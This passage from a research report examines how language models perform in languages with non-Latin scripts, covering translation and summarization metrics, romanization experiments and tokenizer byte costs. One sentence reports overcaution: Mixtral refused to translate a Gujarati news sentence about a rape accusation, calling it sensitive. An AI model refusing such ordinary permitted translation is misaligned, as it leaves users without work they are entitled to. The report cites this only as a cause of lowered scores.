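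| A translation of the same sentence into Chinese | 0.536 |
| An unrelated but fluent Russian sentence | 0.463 |
| Nothing at all | 0.316 |

A COMET score of 0.5 can therefore mean complete failure. COMET scores are also hard to compare between languages, because the metric is trained on human ratings that differ by language. In the data Zouhar and colleagues examined, these ratings averaged 0.841 for English-to-German translations and 0.514 for English-to-Gujarati.

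These flaws do not explain Llama's COMET score of 0.831 in Gujarati. Lower ratings in the training data should, if anything, push Gujarati scores below German ones, and translations into an unrelated language scored far lower in the experiment above. The Kazakh result is even stranger, with a COMET score of 0.836 and a chrF of 0.4. Llama 3.1 8B also has a higher COMET score than Gemma 2 9B in Gujarati (0.831 to 0.694), although its chrF is much lower (7.8 to 41.2).

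The published COMET scores may contain an error. For seven of the eight models in the study's results with at least 7 billion parameters, the scores for translation into German and into Finnish agree to within 0.001. Separate measurements of two unrelated languages would be unlikely to match so often.

The chrF scores are more reliable than the ROUGE-L scores, because BLEU, a metric that counts matching words and short phrases, shows much the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B's BLEU is 10.8 in German and 0.8 in Gujarati, and Gemma 2's is 28.1 and 10.0. Llama's Gujarati is very poor, so its low ROUGE-L score was roughly right, but a good translation would have scored about as low. Llama's near-zero chrF in Kazakh shows that it produced almost no correct Kazakh in Cyrillic letters, but a readable translation in Latin letters would also have scored close to zero.

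Neural metrics and character matching give conflicting results in other studies too. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026) used FLORES-200, the parallel test described earlier, to compare an unmodified Llama model with two versions given extra training in translation. For translation into Assamese, the unmodified model scored highest on a neural metric but below both trained versions on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words. Zouhar and colleagues recommend checking COMET against a metric such as chrF, and using language-identification software to give any translation in the wrong language a score of zero.

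### Reading and writing side by side

By Kargaran and colleagues' estimates, given earlier, two 7B-class models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, understand Kazakh about equally well, at 0.61 and 0.62. But when translating into Kazakh, Gemma has a chrF score of 36.2 and Llama has 0.4. The comparison isn't exact, because the comprehension estimates are for the base models and the translation scores are for the instruction-tuned versions, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Someone choosing a model for Kazakh from comprehension scores alone would see no reason to prefer Gemma.

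*mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from more languages, but for a larger model. It tested Gemma 3 27B, which has about three times as many parameters as a 7B-class model, on both Belebele and FLORES-200 translation. The table gives the model's average for each region as a share of its average for northern, western and southern Europe. The Belebele reading shares include the correction for guessing.

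| Region | Reading comprehension | Translation into English | Translation out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| West and Central Asia | 89% | 90% | 74% |
| South Asia | 82% | 83% | 63% |
| South-East Asia | 77% | 77% | 67% |
| Americas and Oceania | 57% | 66% | 61% |
| Africa | 55% | 55% | 46% |

Outside the Americas and Oceania, the shares for reading and for translation into English are almost identical, which supports treating translation into English as a test of comprehension. The model's performance drops most between reading and writing in South Asia, where most languages have their own scripts. There is no such drop in the Americas and Oceania, where indigenous languages mostly use Latin letters, although all the model's scores there are low.

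This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that non-Latin scripts carry an additional penalty in writing. chrF++ scores for translations out of English are not fully comparable across target languages, so the table omits East Asia. Its share would be 96% for reading and 56% for writing, but much of that drop probably comes from how the metric handles Chinese characters. FLORES also includes many languages that Belebele lacks.

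Model size seems to affect writing in other languages more than reading them. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) tested models smaller and larger than the 7B class, in six directions out of English and six into it. Qwen3-4B averaged a chrF++ of 37.4 out of English and 51.3 into it, a gap of 14 points. Gemma 3 27B averaged 49.4 and 57.2, a gap of 8 points. The larger model scored 12 points higher out of English but only 6 points higher into it. A 7B-class model would presumably fall in between, although these two models differ in developer as well as size.

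Newer training also helps. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested several of Google's Gemma models on FLORES+, an updated FLORES. On one of the paper's two quality scores, Gemma 2 9B scored 91.1 from English into German, 77.3 into Bulgarian, 74.3 into Arabic, 62.9 into Bengali and 56.9 into Azerbaijani. Azerbaijani scored lowest of these, although it uses the Latin alphabet in Azerbaijan. Gemma 3 4B, a later model less than half the size, scored higher in Bengali (67.1) but lower in German (88.8). The gap between German and Bengali therefore shrank from 28 points to 22, partly because the smaller model was worse at German.

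A few developers have trained 7B-class models specifically for translation. These models translate better than general-purpose ones, as discussed in a later section.

### How well translation predicts other abilities

If translation scores reflect a model's general ability in a language, they could stand in for tests that most languages lack. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, using 14 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They had each model translate from English and compared its scores on seven translation metrics with its results on nine other tests in the same languages.

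The relationship was strong. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that the paper uses as its main example, had these median correlations between each metric and the other tests:

| Metric | What it relies on | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | Neural network | 0.91 |
| MetricX | Neural network | 0.89 |
| SSA-COMET | Neural network | 0.87 |
| BLEU | Matching words | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | Matching words | 0.66 |
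| chrF++ | Matching characters and words | 0.63 |

The correlations held across the range of model sizes, including the 7B class, but varied by task. For Phi-4, the median correlation was 0.92 for an African-language version of MMLU and 0.83 for Belebele, but 0.72 for school mathematics and 0.62 for INCLUDE, which draws on local exams. Translation ability is evidently a weaker predictor of performance in mathematics and local knowledge than in general understanding.

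One objection is that a neural metric may give low scores in a language simply because its training data included little of that language. Those scores would then match a model's poor test results regardless of translation quality. Issaka and colleagues reply that BLEU, which is not trained on any language, still reaches 0.79, so most of the signal must come from the translations. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the neural metrics' lead is real. The low figure for chrF++ probably reflects the difficulty of comparing its scores across scripts.

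A high correlation also doesn't show how large the writing gap is. A model could write every language far worse than it reads it, and its languages could still rank in the same order on both kinds of test. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation as an inexpensive first check, followed by tests of specific tasks. Most of their nine tests have the model choose an answer from a list, so they provide little evidence about whether a model that translates well can also write a good letter or summary.

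### Summaries and open-ended answers

Summarization is closer to everyday writing than translation is, since there is no sentence to follow word by word. Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025), in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, used Llama 3 8B and two larger open models to summarize news articles. Llama 3 did somewhat better than Mixtral 8x7B, an older model with several times as many parameters, but worse than Cohere's Aya-101, which has 12.9 billion parameters and covers far more languages. mT5-base, a much smaller model that Palen-Michel and Lignos had trained on summaries in many languages at once, outperformed even Aya-101.

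Comparing Aya-101 with that smaller model in each language avoids some of the trouble with comparing ROUGE scores between languages. (The scores for non-Latin scripts are well above zero, so the software evidently kept their characters.)

| Language | Script | Aya-101, ROUGE-L | mT5-base, ROUGE-L | Aya-101 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | Latin | 16.9 | 21.6 | 78% |
| Kurmanji Kurdish | Latin | 19.3 | 27.0 | 71% |
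| Macedonian | Cyrillic | 18.4 | 20.9 | 88% |
| Georgian | Georgian | 19.8 | 24.2 | 82% |
| Armenian | Armenian | 20.9 | 26.5 | 79% |
| Sorani Kurdish | Arabic | 18.2 | 34.7 | 52% |
| Khmer | Khmer | 13.8 | 31.3 | 44% |

Khmer and Sorani score far below the two Latin-script languages, but Macedonian, Georgian and Armenian do at least as well as them. These figures show no uniform script gap in summarization, at least for a model designed to cover many languages. Llama 3 8B often doesn't write its summary in the right language at all, a more basic problem described below.

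ROUGE remains a weak measure of summaries even when the software keeps every character. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human ratings of summary completeness in languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, where a word can carry several grammatical prefixes and endings. With the standard method, the correlation was −0.23, so more complete summaries tended to score slightly lower. A suitable tokenizer raised it only to 0.08, which is almost no relationship.

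Many researchers now have a language model grade the summaries instead. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) uses this method partly because ROUGE needs a tokenizer, and many languages have no well-established one. But Palen-Michel and Lignos caution that model judges may be less reliable in less-resourced languages, so part of a summary gap measured this way could come from the judge's errors.

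The evidence on open-ended writing is even less reliable. *GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 multilingual tests, including instruction-following in 119 languages and creative writing in 240. It scores both only by self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's texts resemble one another. A low score indicates variety, but meaningless text can also be very varied. Judging quality requires people who read the language, and few studies have enough of them to cover many languages.

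### Wrong languages, foreign characters and endless loops

The most visible failure is off-target output, text in a language or script the user didn't ask for. Palen-Michel and Lignos ran language-identification software on the summaries from their smaller models and found that Llama 3 8B and Mixtral often answered in English. The proportion tended to be highest in non-Latin scripts, and averaged more than 30% in Amharic, Georgian, Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Both models were quantized, which may have made the problem worse.

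When Palen-Michel and Lignos read these answers, they found that some were good English summaries of the article, which suggests that the model had understood it. Others apologized for being unable to do the task, or asked for an article that was already in the prompt. Some began in the right language and drifted into English partway through. Giving a score of zero for the wrong language hides these differences, although only some of the failures suggest a problem with comprehension. A later section covers why a model can understand a text and still fail at the writing stage.

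Extra remarks are a milder version of the same problem. Sayeedi and colleagues quote an example in which Gemma 2 9B translated an Estonian sentence adequately, then offered to translate other Estonian phrases. They also found that Mixtral refused to translate a Gujarati news sentence about a politician's accusation of rape on the grounds that the content was sensitive. Both responses would lower a translation score without showing much about how well the model knows the language.

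Foreign characters can also turn up inside otherwise normal text. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 stories in Urdu, which uses a form of the Arabic script. All three models are far larger than the 7B class. Software then flagged every word containing a character outside the Urdu range.

| | GPT-5.1 | Qwen-3-Max | DeepSeek-3.1 | Total |
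|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words written | 49,199 | 42,827 | 59,939 | 151,965 |
| Words with foreign characters | 11 | 14 | 61 | 86 |
| Stories affected, out of 31 each | 6 | 3 | 15 | 24 |

Foreign characters appeared in only about one word in 1,800, but they affected a quarter of the stories. Latin letters accounted for 67 of the 86 cases, often as whole English words such as "hospital" or "career". In 33 cases, the foreign characters were inside an Urdu word. Most of Qwen's cases came from one story, where it replaced two letters of the Urdu word "haji" (a Muslim who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca) with the Latin "a" and "j" ten times. DeepSeek attached the English ending "-ities" to the Urdu word for "formal". It also inserted Chinese words whose meaning fitted the sentence, including the one for "serious".

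A native speaker marked 316 grammar errors in the same stories, nearly four times the number of words with foreign characters. Many involved features that English lacks, such as grammatical gender and the marker that Urdu adds to the subject of certain past-tense verbs.

The models' stories were also more repetitive in Urdu. Adeeba and colleagues asked them to write stories in English for seven of the same titles, and found that they repeated the title 3.5 to 5.8 times as often in Urdu. Given the title of Ismat Chughtai's "The Quilt", a 1942 story that uses a quilt as a metaphor for hidden desire, Qwen wrote about an actual quilt and used the word 35 times. No metric based on matching words or characters would have caught this, since there was no correct story to compare it with.

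These rates don't apply directly to 7B-class models, which are likely to do worse. Adeeba and colleagues also tried an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but dropped it from the study because it began repeating itself endlessly after about 500 words of Urdu.

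## Is the script itself the cause, or the scarcity of text in those languages?

Most of the evidence points to scarce text as the cause, and in particular to how much text a model was trained on in a given language and script. Large models answer Kazakh exam questions better in Cyrillic than in Latin script, but Crimean Tatar questions better in Latin script. In both cases, the better script is the one with more text online. Comparisons between languages rarely show this so clearly, because languages with non-Latin scripts tend to differ from English in several ways at once.

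Statisticians call such tangled differences confounds. As the example of Amharic showed, the main ones are scarce text and a grammar far from English.

Test difficulty can also differ between languages. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) contains school exam questions in eight Turkic languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher in Kazakh, which mostly uses Cyrillic, than in Turkish (46.4% against 44.4%), although Turkish uses Latin script and has far more text online. But the Kazakh mathematics questions cover only middle school, while the Turkish ones are modelled on university entrance exams, so easier questions may be hiding a gap. Translated tests keep the difficulty more even but add translation errors, often in the languages with the least text.

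Researchers have tried to separate the effects of script and text scarcity in two ways. One is to compare many languages and measure how closely scores correlate with each factor. The other is to keep the language the same and change only its script.

### Comparing many languages

Guo and Sasano, in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?* (2026), tested six open models, three of them in the 7B class, in 37 languages. They measured a language's resources as the base-10 logarithm of its page count in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so ten times as many pages adds one unit. They measured grammatical distance by comparing each language's sentence structure with that of English, using a database of language features.

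The models took Belebele, the reading test, and MMLU-ProX, a harder exam of knowledge and reasoning. They also translated English sentences into each language and back again, and software compared the result with the original. The table shows how strongly scores correlated with each factor. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

| Task | Model | Grammatical distance | Web text | Both combined |
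|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.41 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Belebele | Mistral 7B v0.3 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Belebele | Qwen3-8B | −0.45 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-ProX | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-ProX | Mistral 7B v0.3 | −0.73 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| MMLU-ProX | Qwen3-8B | −0.63 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Round-trip translation | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.63 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Round-trip translation | Mistral 7B v0.3 | −0.63 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
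| Round-trip translation | Qwen3-8B | −0.61 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Both factors matter in every row. Grammatical distance has the stronger correlation in translation, where the model has to write the language as well as read it. Together, the two factors account for 36% to 76% of the variation between languages (the square of the last column).

The combined figures are somewhat flattering. Guo and Sasano gave each language *l* the score

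*f*(*l*) = *α* · 10 · (1 − distance) + (1 − *α*) · resources,

and tried every weight *α* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, keeping the best one for each model and task. Setting *α* to 0 or 1 leaves only one factor, so the best combination can never do worse than the better factor alone. The improvement in translation is still too large to dismiss easily, since the two factors reach only 0.40 and 0.63 separately in Llama but 0.70 together.

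Guo and Sasano's study doesn't include script as a factor, so it can't rule script out as a cause. Korean, for example, did worse in round-trip translation than its amount of web text would predict. They attribute this to Korean grammar, but Korean also has its own script, which would explain the shortfall just as well. The study also leaves out languages with less than 0.1% of web pages, where the gap tends to be widest.

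Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) included script in their analysis in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*. They tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, all far larger than the 7B class, on short questions in 12 languages. A typical item states who deceived whom, once in the active voice and once in the passive, and then asks a yes-or-no question. Native speakers averaged 94% to 98% across the languages. GPT-4o scored 94% in Spanish, 82% in English, 72% in Greek and 59% in Japanese.

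The team then modelled accuracy using each language's script, its number of speakers and the similarity of its vocabulary to Spanish and English. The number of speakers had a larger effect among non-Latin languages. In GPT-4o, its coefficient was 0.6 for those languages and 0.05 for Latin ones, and the contrast was similar in the other two models. Moskvina and colleagues conclude that scarce resources do more harm in non-Latin scripts, and that these languages need substantially more data to reach the same accuracy.

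Catalan and Greek show why the script itself could be a cause. Both have relatively few speakers, but GPT-4o scored 92% in Catalan and 72% in Greek. Training on Spanish and French text can help a model with Catalan, whereas no other major language uses the Greek alphabet.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the number of speakers is a poor measure of the amount of training text and the non-Latin group has only five languages: Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Japanese and Russian. Japanese scored lowest in all three models despite having abundant text online, so scarcity can't explain its result. Each model gave 5,040 answers per language, which makes the estimates look very precise, but the thousands of answers in Greek count as only one example of a language with its own alphabet.

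### The same questions in two alphabets

Changing only the script removes most of these problems. Isbarov and colleagues converted their exam questions in four languages from one alphabet to another, which software can do with very few errors. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower three models scored in Latin letters than in the language's other script. The word counts come from FineWeb 2, a large collection of web text.

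| Language | Words in Latin letters | Words in the other script | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean Tatar | 21 million | 2 million (Cyrillic) | +13.9 | +14.2 | +6.3 |
| Uzbek | 617 million | 492 million (Cyrillic) | +0.7 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| Uyghur | Not in FineWeb 2 | Not in FineWeb 2 (Arabic) | −6.3 | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| Kazakh | 0 | 1,837 million (Cyrillic) | −4.7 | −10.2 | −12.2 |

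Models do better in whichever script has more text. If Latin letters were inherently easier for models, the differences would all favor Latin script. Uzbek, with similar amounts of text in both scripts, shows almost no difference. Uyghur is missing from the word counts, but nearly all Uyghur text uses Arabic letters, and the models do better in those. The earlier estimates for Gemma 2 9B fit this pattern, since it handled Arabic better in Arabic script and Banjar better in Latin script.

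A model can keep much of its ability in a language when the text is in an unfamiliar script. After correction for guessing, Gemma 2 27B kept about 64% of its Kazakh ability when the questions were switched to Latin script, even though FineWeb 2 contains no Kazakh in Latin script. Its knowledge of related languages such as Turkish may have helped.

The one large exception was Llama 3.1 70B's result on Uyghur questions. It scored 28.5% in Arabic script, close to guessing, but 41.3% in Latin script. It probably processed the Arabic script too poorly for the usual advantage to appear. The comparison also covers only one language family, and all its models are larger than the 7B class.

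A reverse experiment suggests that an unfamiliar script can do harm even when the amount of text in the language hardly matters. *Linguini* (Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Most involve languages with almost no text online, and each provides all the information needed to solve it. The study took 16 puzzles that Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, solved well in Latin letters and replaced the letters with those of other alphabets. The model's score fell from 86% to 65% in Greek letters, 63% in Georgian, 56% in Cyrillic and 39% in Armenian.

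Part of that fall comes from how the team chose the puzzles. They kept only those on which the model had already scored at least 75% in Latin letters, so some of its successes were probably lucky and wouldn't carry over to a second attempt. The letter-by-letter replacement may also have obscured sound patterns that a solver needs. But selection doesn't easily explain the large difference between Greek and Armenian letters, since the puzzles were the same.

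### Giving 7B models romanized text

The most direct evidence for the 7B class comes from older models. In *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave three of these models text in its native script, in Latin letters, or in both. They produced the Latin versions with a program called Uroman and kept all instructions in English.

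The models had to find the names of people, places and organizations in sentences, and to sort sentences by topic in two tests, the general SIB-200 and Taxi1500, which uses Bible verses. The scores are averages over languages with non-Latin scripts.

| Model | Task | Native script | Latin letters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Finding names | 66.8 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Topics, SIB-200 | 37.2 | 21.6 | 48.5 |
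| Llama 2 7B | Topics, Bible verses | 44.8 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Finding names | 69.5 | 71.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Topics, SIB-200 | 50.6 | 33.2 | 48.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Topics, Bible verses | 54.6 | 51.1 | 54.3 |
| BLOOM 7B | Finding names | 65.6 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| BLOOM 7B | Topics, SIB-200 | 53.5 | 24.3 | 53.2 |
| BLOOM 7B | Topics, Bible verses | 48.1 | 45.7 | 47.4 |

Romanization improved all three models' scores at finding names, but only by 1 to 4 points. The gains of up to 25% reported in the study's abstract come from a version of BLOOM with 1 billion parameters. On SIB-200, using only Latin letters lowered the models' scores by 16 to 29 points. Providing the text in both scripts raised Llama 2's score by 11 points but slightly lowered the other two models' scores.

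Replacing the original letters with Latin ones helped much less than it should have if unfamiliar letters were the main obstacle. The Latin version contains the same words, and these models were trained on far more text in Latin script than in any other, but little of it was Amharic or Georgian.

Newer and larger models show the same tendency. *VakyArth* (2026) tested whether models understand implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The models answered 76.5% of questions correctly in native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. The difference varied widely, even within a language. In Malayalam, Qwen3-32B scored 23 points higher in native script, while Cohere's Command-A scored slightly higher in Latin letters. In Hindi, Command-A did equally well in both scripts.

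*Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of work on converting text between scripts, found few studies that had tried it with models that generate text.

### Health messages from India

Converted test questions have consistent spelling, unlike the messages people write themselves. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied a sample of 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian charity that advises mothers and pregnant women. The title refers to the drop in model performance from native script to Latin letters within a language, not to a gap between languages. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Most of the Hindi messages (702 of 860) were in Latin letters.

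Models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to judge. The team scored them by weighted F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The strongest models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages than on native-script ones. The drop was considerably larger in the smaller models, which included Qwen2.5-7B.

The lower scores on romanized messages came mainly from non-urgent ones. Four of the strongest models correctly labelled 67.4% of non-urgent messages in Latin letters, compared with 83.4% in native script. Most of the additional errors involved calling a clear message too vague. The models recognized emergencies at nearly the same rate in both scripts, 65.4% in Latin letters and 66.8% in native script.

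People who write in Latin letters may ask different questions, so a controlled test used GPT-4o to translate 453 English health questions into all six languages in both scripts. The average drop was still 5.4 points. This test comes close to isolating the effect of script, although GPT-4o may translate less well into romanized Kannada than into Kannada script.

In another test, GPT-4o converted the real romanized messages into native script or English before two models labelled them. The table shows the two models' weighted F1 scores.

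| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Romanized, as sent | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Romanized, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Native script, as sent | 78.5 | 78.2 |

Converting the romanized messages to native script removed nearly all of the difference, which is strong evidence against the idea that these messages simply describe harder cases. However, some of the gain may come from GPT-4o correcting typing errors as it converted the text.

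The source of the errors varied by language. Khullar and colleagues used a second model to check whether Qwen3-32B's written reasoning had captured the meaning of each romanized question it got wrong. In the controlled test, the reasoning had captured the meaning for 92% of the Hindi errors but only 31% of the Telugu ones. Even when Qwen3-32B understood both versions of a question, it scored about 4 points lower on the romanized one. That average includes a loss of 11 points in Kannada and a small gain in Punjabi.

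### Writing in Latin letters

Latin script doesn't make these languages easy for models to write either. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) asked four models to translate 142 English questions and answers into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. All four are larger than 7B-class models, and only Qwen3.5-35B is open-weight.

Two of the models failed in opposite ways. Gemini 2.5-flash included native-script or other non-Latin characters in 24 of its Telugu responses, 19 in Kannada and 8 in Hindi. Qwen3.5-35B never did this, but it returned the English text unchanged 16 times for Telugu, 19 for Kannada and 3 for Hindi. Native speakers rated a selection of Qwen3.5-35B's responses at 8.3 out of 12 in Hindi, 4.1 in Telugu and 2.9 in Kannada.

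Romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada all use the Latin script, so script can't account for such large differences between them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that romanized Hindi is much more common in training data than romanized Telugu or Kannada. The ratings are only a rough guide, since each language had a single rater and the selection deliberately included failures. The study also had no native-script version, so it can't show whether Qwen would have done better in Kannada script.

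Automatic scoring missed some of the worst failures. When Qwen returned English text unchanged instead of responding in Telugu, one popular measure of similarity in meaning scored the output a perfect 1.0. Qwen's romanized Telugu averaged only 0.67 on the same measure.

### Why Latin letters help in some cases and hurt in others

Romanization helps most when it turns an unfamiliar word into one the model has already learned. The Russian spelling of "Putin", once romanized, matches the spelling in English news, which explains the gains in finding names. Ma and colleagues suggest that the many names in Bible verses also explain why romanization did so little damage there. Most ordinary words gain nothing. The Tamil word for "water", for example, looks no more like the English word when written as "thanneer".

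Romanization can make a text harder to read. Without tone marks, the syllable "shi" can stand for dozens of different Chinese characters. Hindi speakers writing informally in Latin script may spell the word for "not" as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi", so each spelling appears in training data less often than a single standard spelling would.

The benefit also depends on how well the model already handles the native script. Llama 2 had the lowest native-script score on SIB-200 and was the only model that improved when given both the native-script and Latin-script versions. Latin letters can also save tokens because of the byte premium, but shorter text helps little if the model interprets it less accurately.

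Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They identified units (single neurons, or patterns found across many neurons) that respond mainly to one language. They then compared the units for native-script text with those for a romanized version of the same sentences, using the Jaccard similarity:

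*J* = units in both sets / units in either set.

Identical sets would score 1. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the score was typically below 0.3 between native and romanized text, and close to 0 between romanized text and English. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed the same separation. The models therefore don't process romanized Hindi as if it were English, and they don't fully connect it with what they learned from Hindi in Devanagari.

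This doesn't mean the model fails to understand romanized text. Verma and colleagues found that the larger models could translate it fairly well. Their method also deliberately selects units that respond to few languages, so it tends to leave out units that represent meaning shared between languages.

That may explain an apparent conflict with other research. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), Karne found that the same sentence in two scripts activates largely overlapping features. The choice of language could matter too. Karne used Serbian, whose speakers use both scripts about equally often, so a model has probably read plenty of each. Verma and colleagues used software to romanize languages that are rarely written in Latin script.

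### Are some languages harder to model?

Shani and colleagues trace most gaps to developers' choices rather than to the inherent difficulty of some languages. They blame tokenizers, training mixes, and competition between very different languages for the same parameters. They point out that children everywhere reliably learn their own language, and that there is no universal ranking of easy and hard ones.

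Their most detailed evidence concerns word structure. Turkish expresses "from our houses" in a single word, "evlerimizden", and can build a huge number of such forms. In 2018, Cotterell and colleagues found that models predicted text less well in languages with many word forms. The difference largely disappeared when they replaced each word with its dictionary form, which made rich word structure look like an obstacle.

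Later work weakened that conclusion. Shani and colleagues describe how tokenizers that cut words at meaningful boundaries, such as "ev-ler-imiz-den", reduce the difference. A model can then learn each ending once and reuse it. Arnett and Bergen found in 2025 that word structure predicts performance much less well after controlling for tokenization and the amount of text. At least part of the apparent difficulty of these languages came from poorly chosen tokens.

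The results for languages written in two alphabets fit this argument well, since the script that performs better depends on the available text. The effect of grammatical distance fits too, though less obviously. Korean and English are equally far from each other, so the distance puts Korean at a disadvantage only because developers train their models mostly on English. Adding Korean text may therefore help less than its quantity suggests, as long as English still dominates the training data.

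The Japanese results are harder to explain. Japanese has plenty of text, and native speakers found the comprehension questions easy, but all three large models did worse in Japanese than in any other language. Tokenization or the mixture of scripts might be responsible, but Moskvina and colleagues tested neither. Until someone does, these results are a reason to doubt that more text alone would close every gap.

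Much of the survey's evidence measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and Shani and colleagues warn that good prediction doesn't guarantee good performance on real tasks. They also acknowledge that languages with very little text may behave differently. The problem in those languages isn't purely a design choice, because developers can choose a better tokenizer for Khmer but can't train on Khmer text that doesn't exist.

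Researchers can't fully separate the effect of script from the effect of scarce text by testing finished models, because developers rarely publish how much text in each language and script they trained on. Controlled pretraining experiments can separate the two more reliably, because the researchers choose exactly what data each model is trained on.

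## How does tokenization put non-Latin text at a disadvantage?

A tokenizer often uses two or three times as many tokens for a sentence in a non-Latin script as for its English translation, and for a few scripts more than ten times as many. Part of the difference comes from UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, which uses two or three bytes for most non-Latin characters but one for each English letter. Many tokenizers widen the gap by packing more bytes into each English token. Longer sequences take up more of the model's context window and training budget. Languages with longer sequences also tend to have lower accuracy, but scarce training text can cause both problems.

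### From characters to bytes

The Unicode standard gives every character a number, called a code point. Code points don't always match what a reader would count as letters. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते ("namaste") has six code points: four consonants, a mark that joins two of them, and a vowel sign.

UTF-8 encodes each code point as one to four bytes. Unaccented Latin letters take one byte. Most accented Latin letters take two, as do Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters. Devanagari, Thai, Georgian, Ethiopic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters take three. "Hello" is therefore 5 bytes long and नमस्ते is 18.

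### From bytes to tokens

Most recent tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. It searches a sample of text for the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces the pair everywhere in the sample. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developer has chosen. When new text arrives, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. (The Llama 2 and Gemma tokenizers start from characters and use bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary, which has a similar effect on rare scripts.)

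With no merges, "hello" takes 5 tokens and नमस्ते takes 18. Four merges are enough to make "hello" a single token: "h" with "e", "l" with "l", "he" with "ll", and "hell" with "o".

The Hindi word needs 13 merges. Each of its six characters starts with the byte E0 in hexadecimal, followed by A4 in four of them and A5 in the other two. Merging E0 with A4 removes four tokens, and merging E0 with A5 removes two more. Six more merges complete the characters, and five join them into one word.

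| Merges learned for each word | Tokens in "hello" | Tokens in नमस्ते |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 |

Real tokenizers don't divide merges evenly among languages, because they learn the most frequent ones in their training sample. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Its tokenizer splits the common Arabic word for "why" into single letters and the four-letter Bulgarian word for it into six tokens. Yet it has a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", a string that probably came from scraped web pages.

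The rule a tokenizer uses to split text can also prevent merges. Before merging, most tokenizers split text into word-like chunks, and no token can span two chunks. Some define a word as an unbroken run of letters, but Unicode classifies the joining mark and the vowel sign in नमस्ते as marks, not letters. These tokenizers split the word at both, so it can never become one token, however much Hindi their training sample contains. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* finds that a better splitting rule is necessary but not enough. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer handles the marks properly but still needs 4.29 tokens per word of Nepali, which is written in Devanagari like Hindi, because its training sample contained little text in that script.

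### The byte premium

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define the byte premium of language A relative to language B as

byte premium = bytes needed in A / bytes needed in B,

where both texts have the same content. The table gives their values relative to English, calculated from translated text.

| Language | Script | Bytes per character | Byte premium |
|---|---|---|---|
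| German | Latin | 1, or 2 with an accent | 1.05 |
| Indonesian | Latin | 1 | 1.18 |
| Korean | Hangul | 3 | 1.29 |
| Japanese | Mixed | 3 | 1.32 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 2 | 1.47 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 3 | 1.72 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 2 | 1.82 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 3 | 2.37 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 3 | 2.73 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 3 | 3.91 |
| Georgian | Georgian | 3 | 4.34 |
| Burmese | Burmese | 3 | 5.10 |

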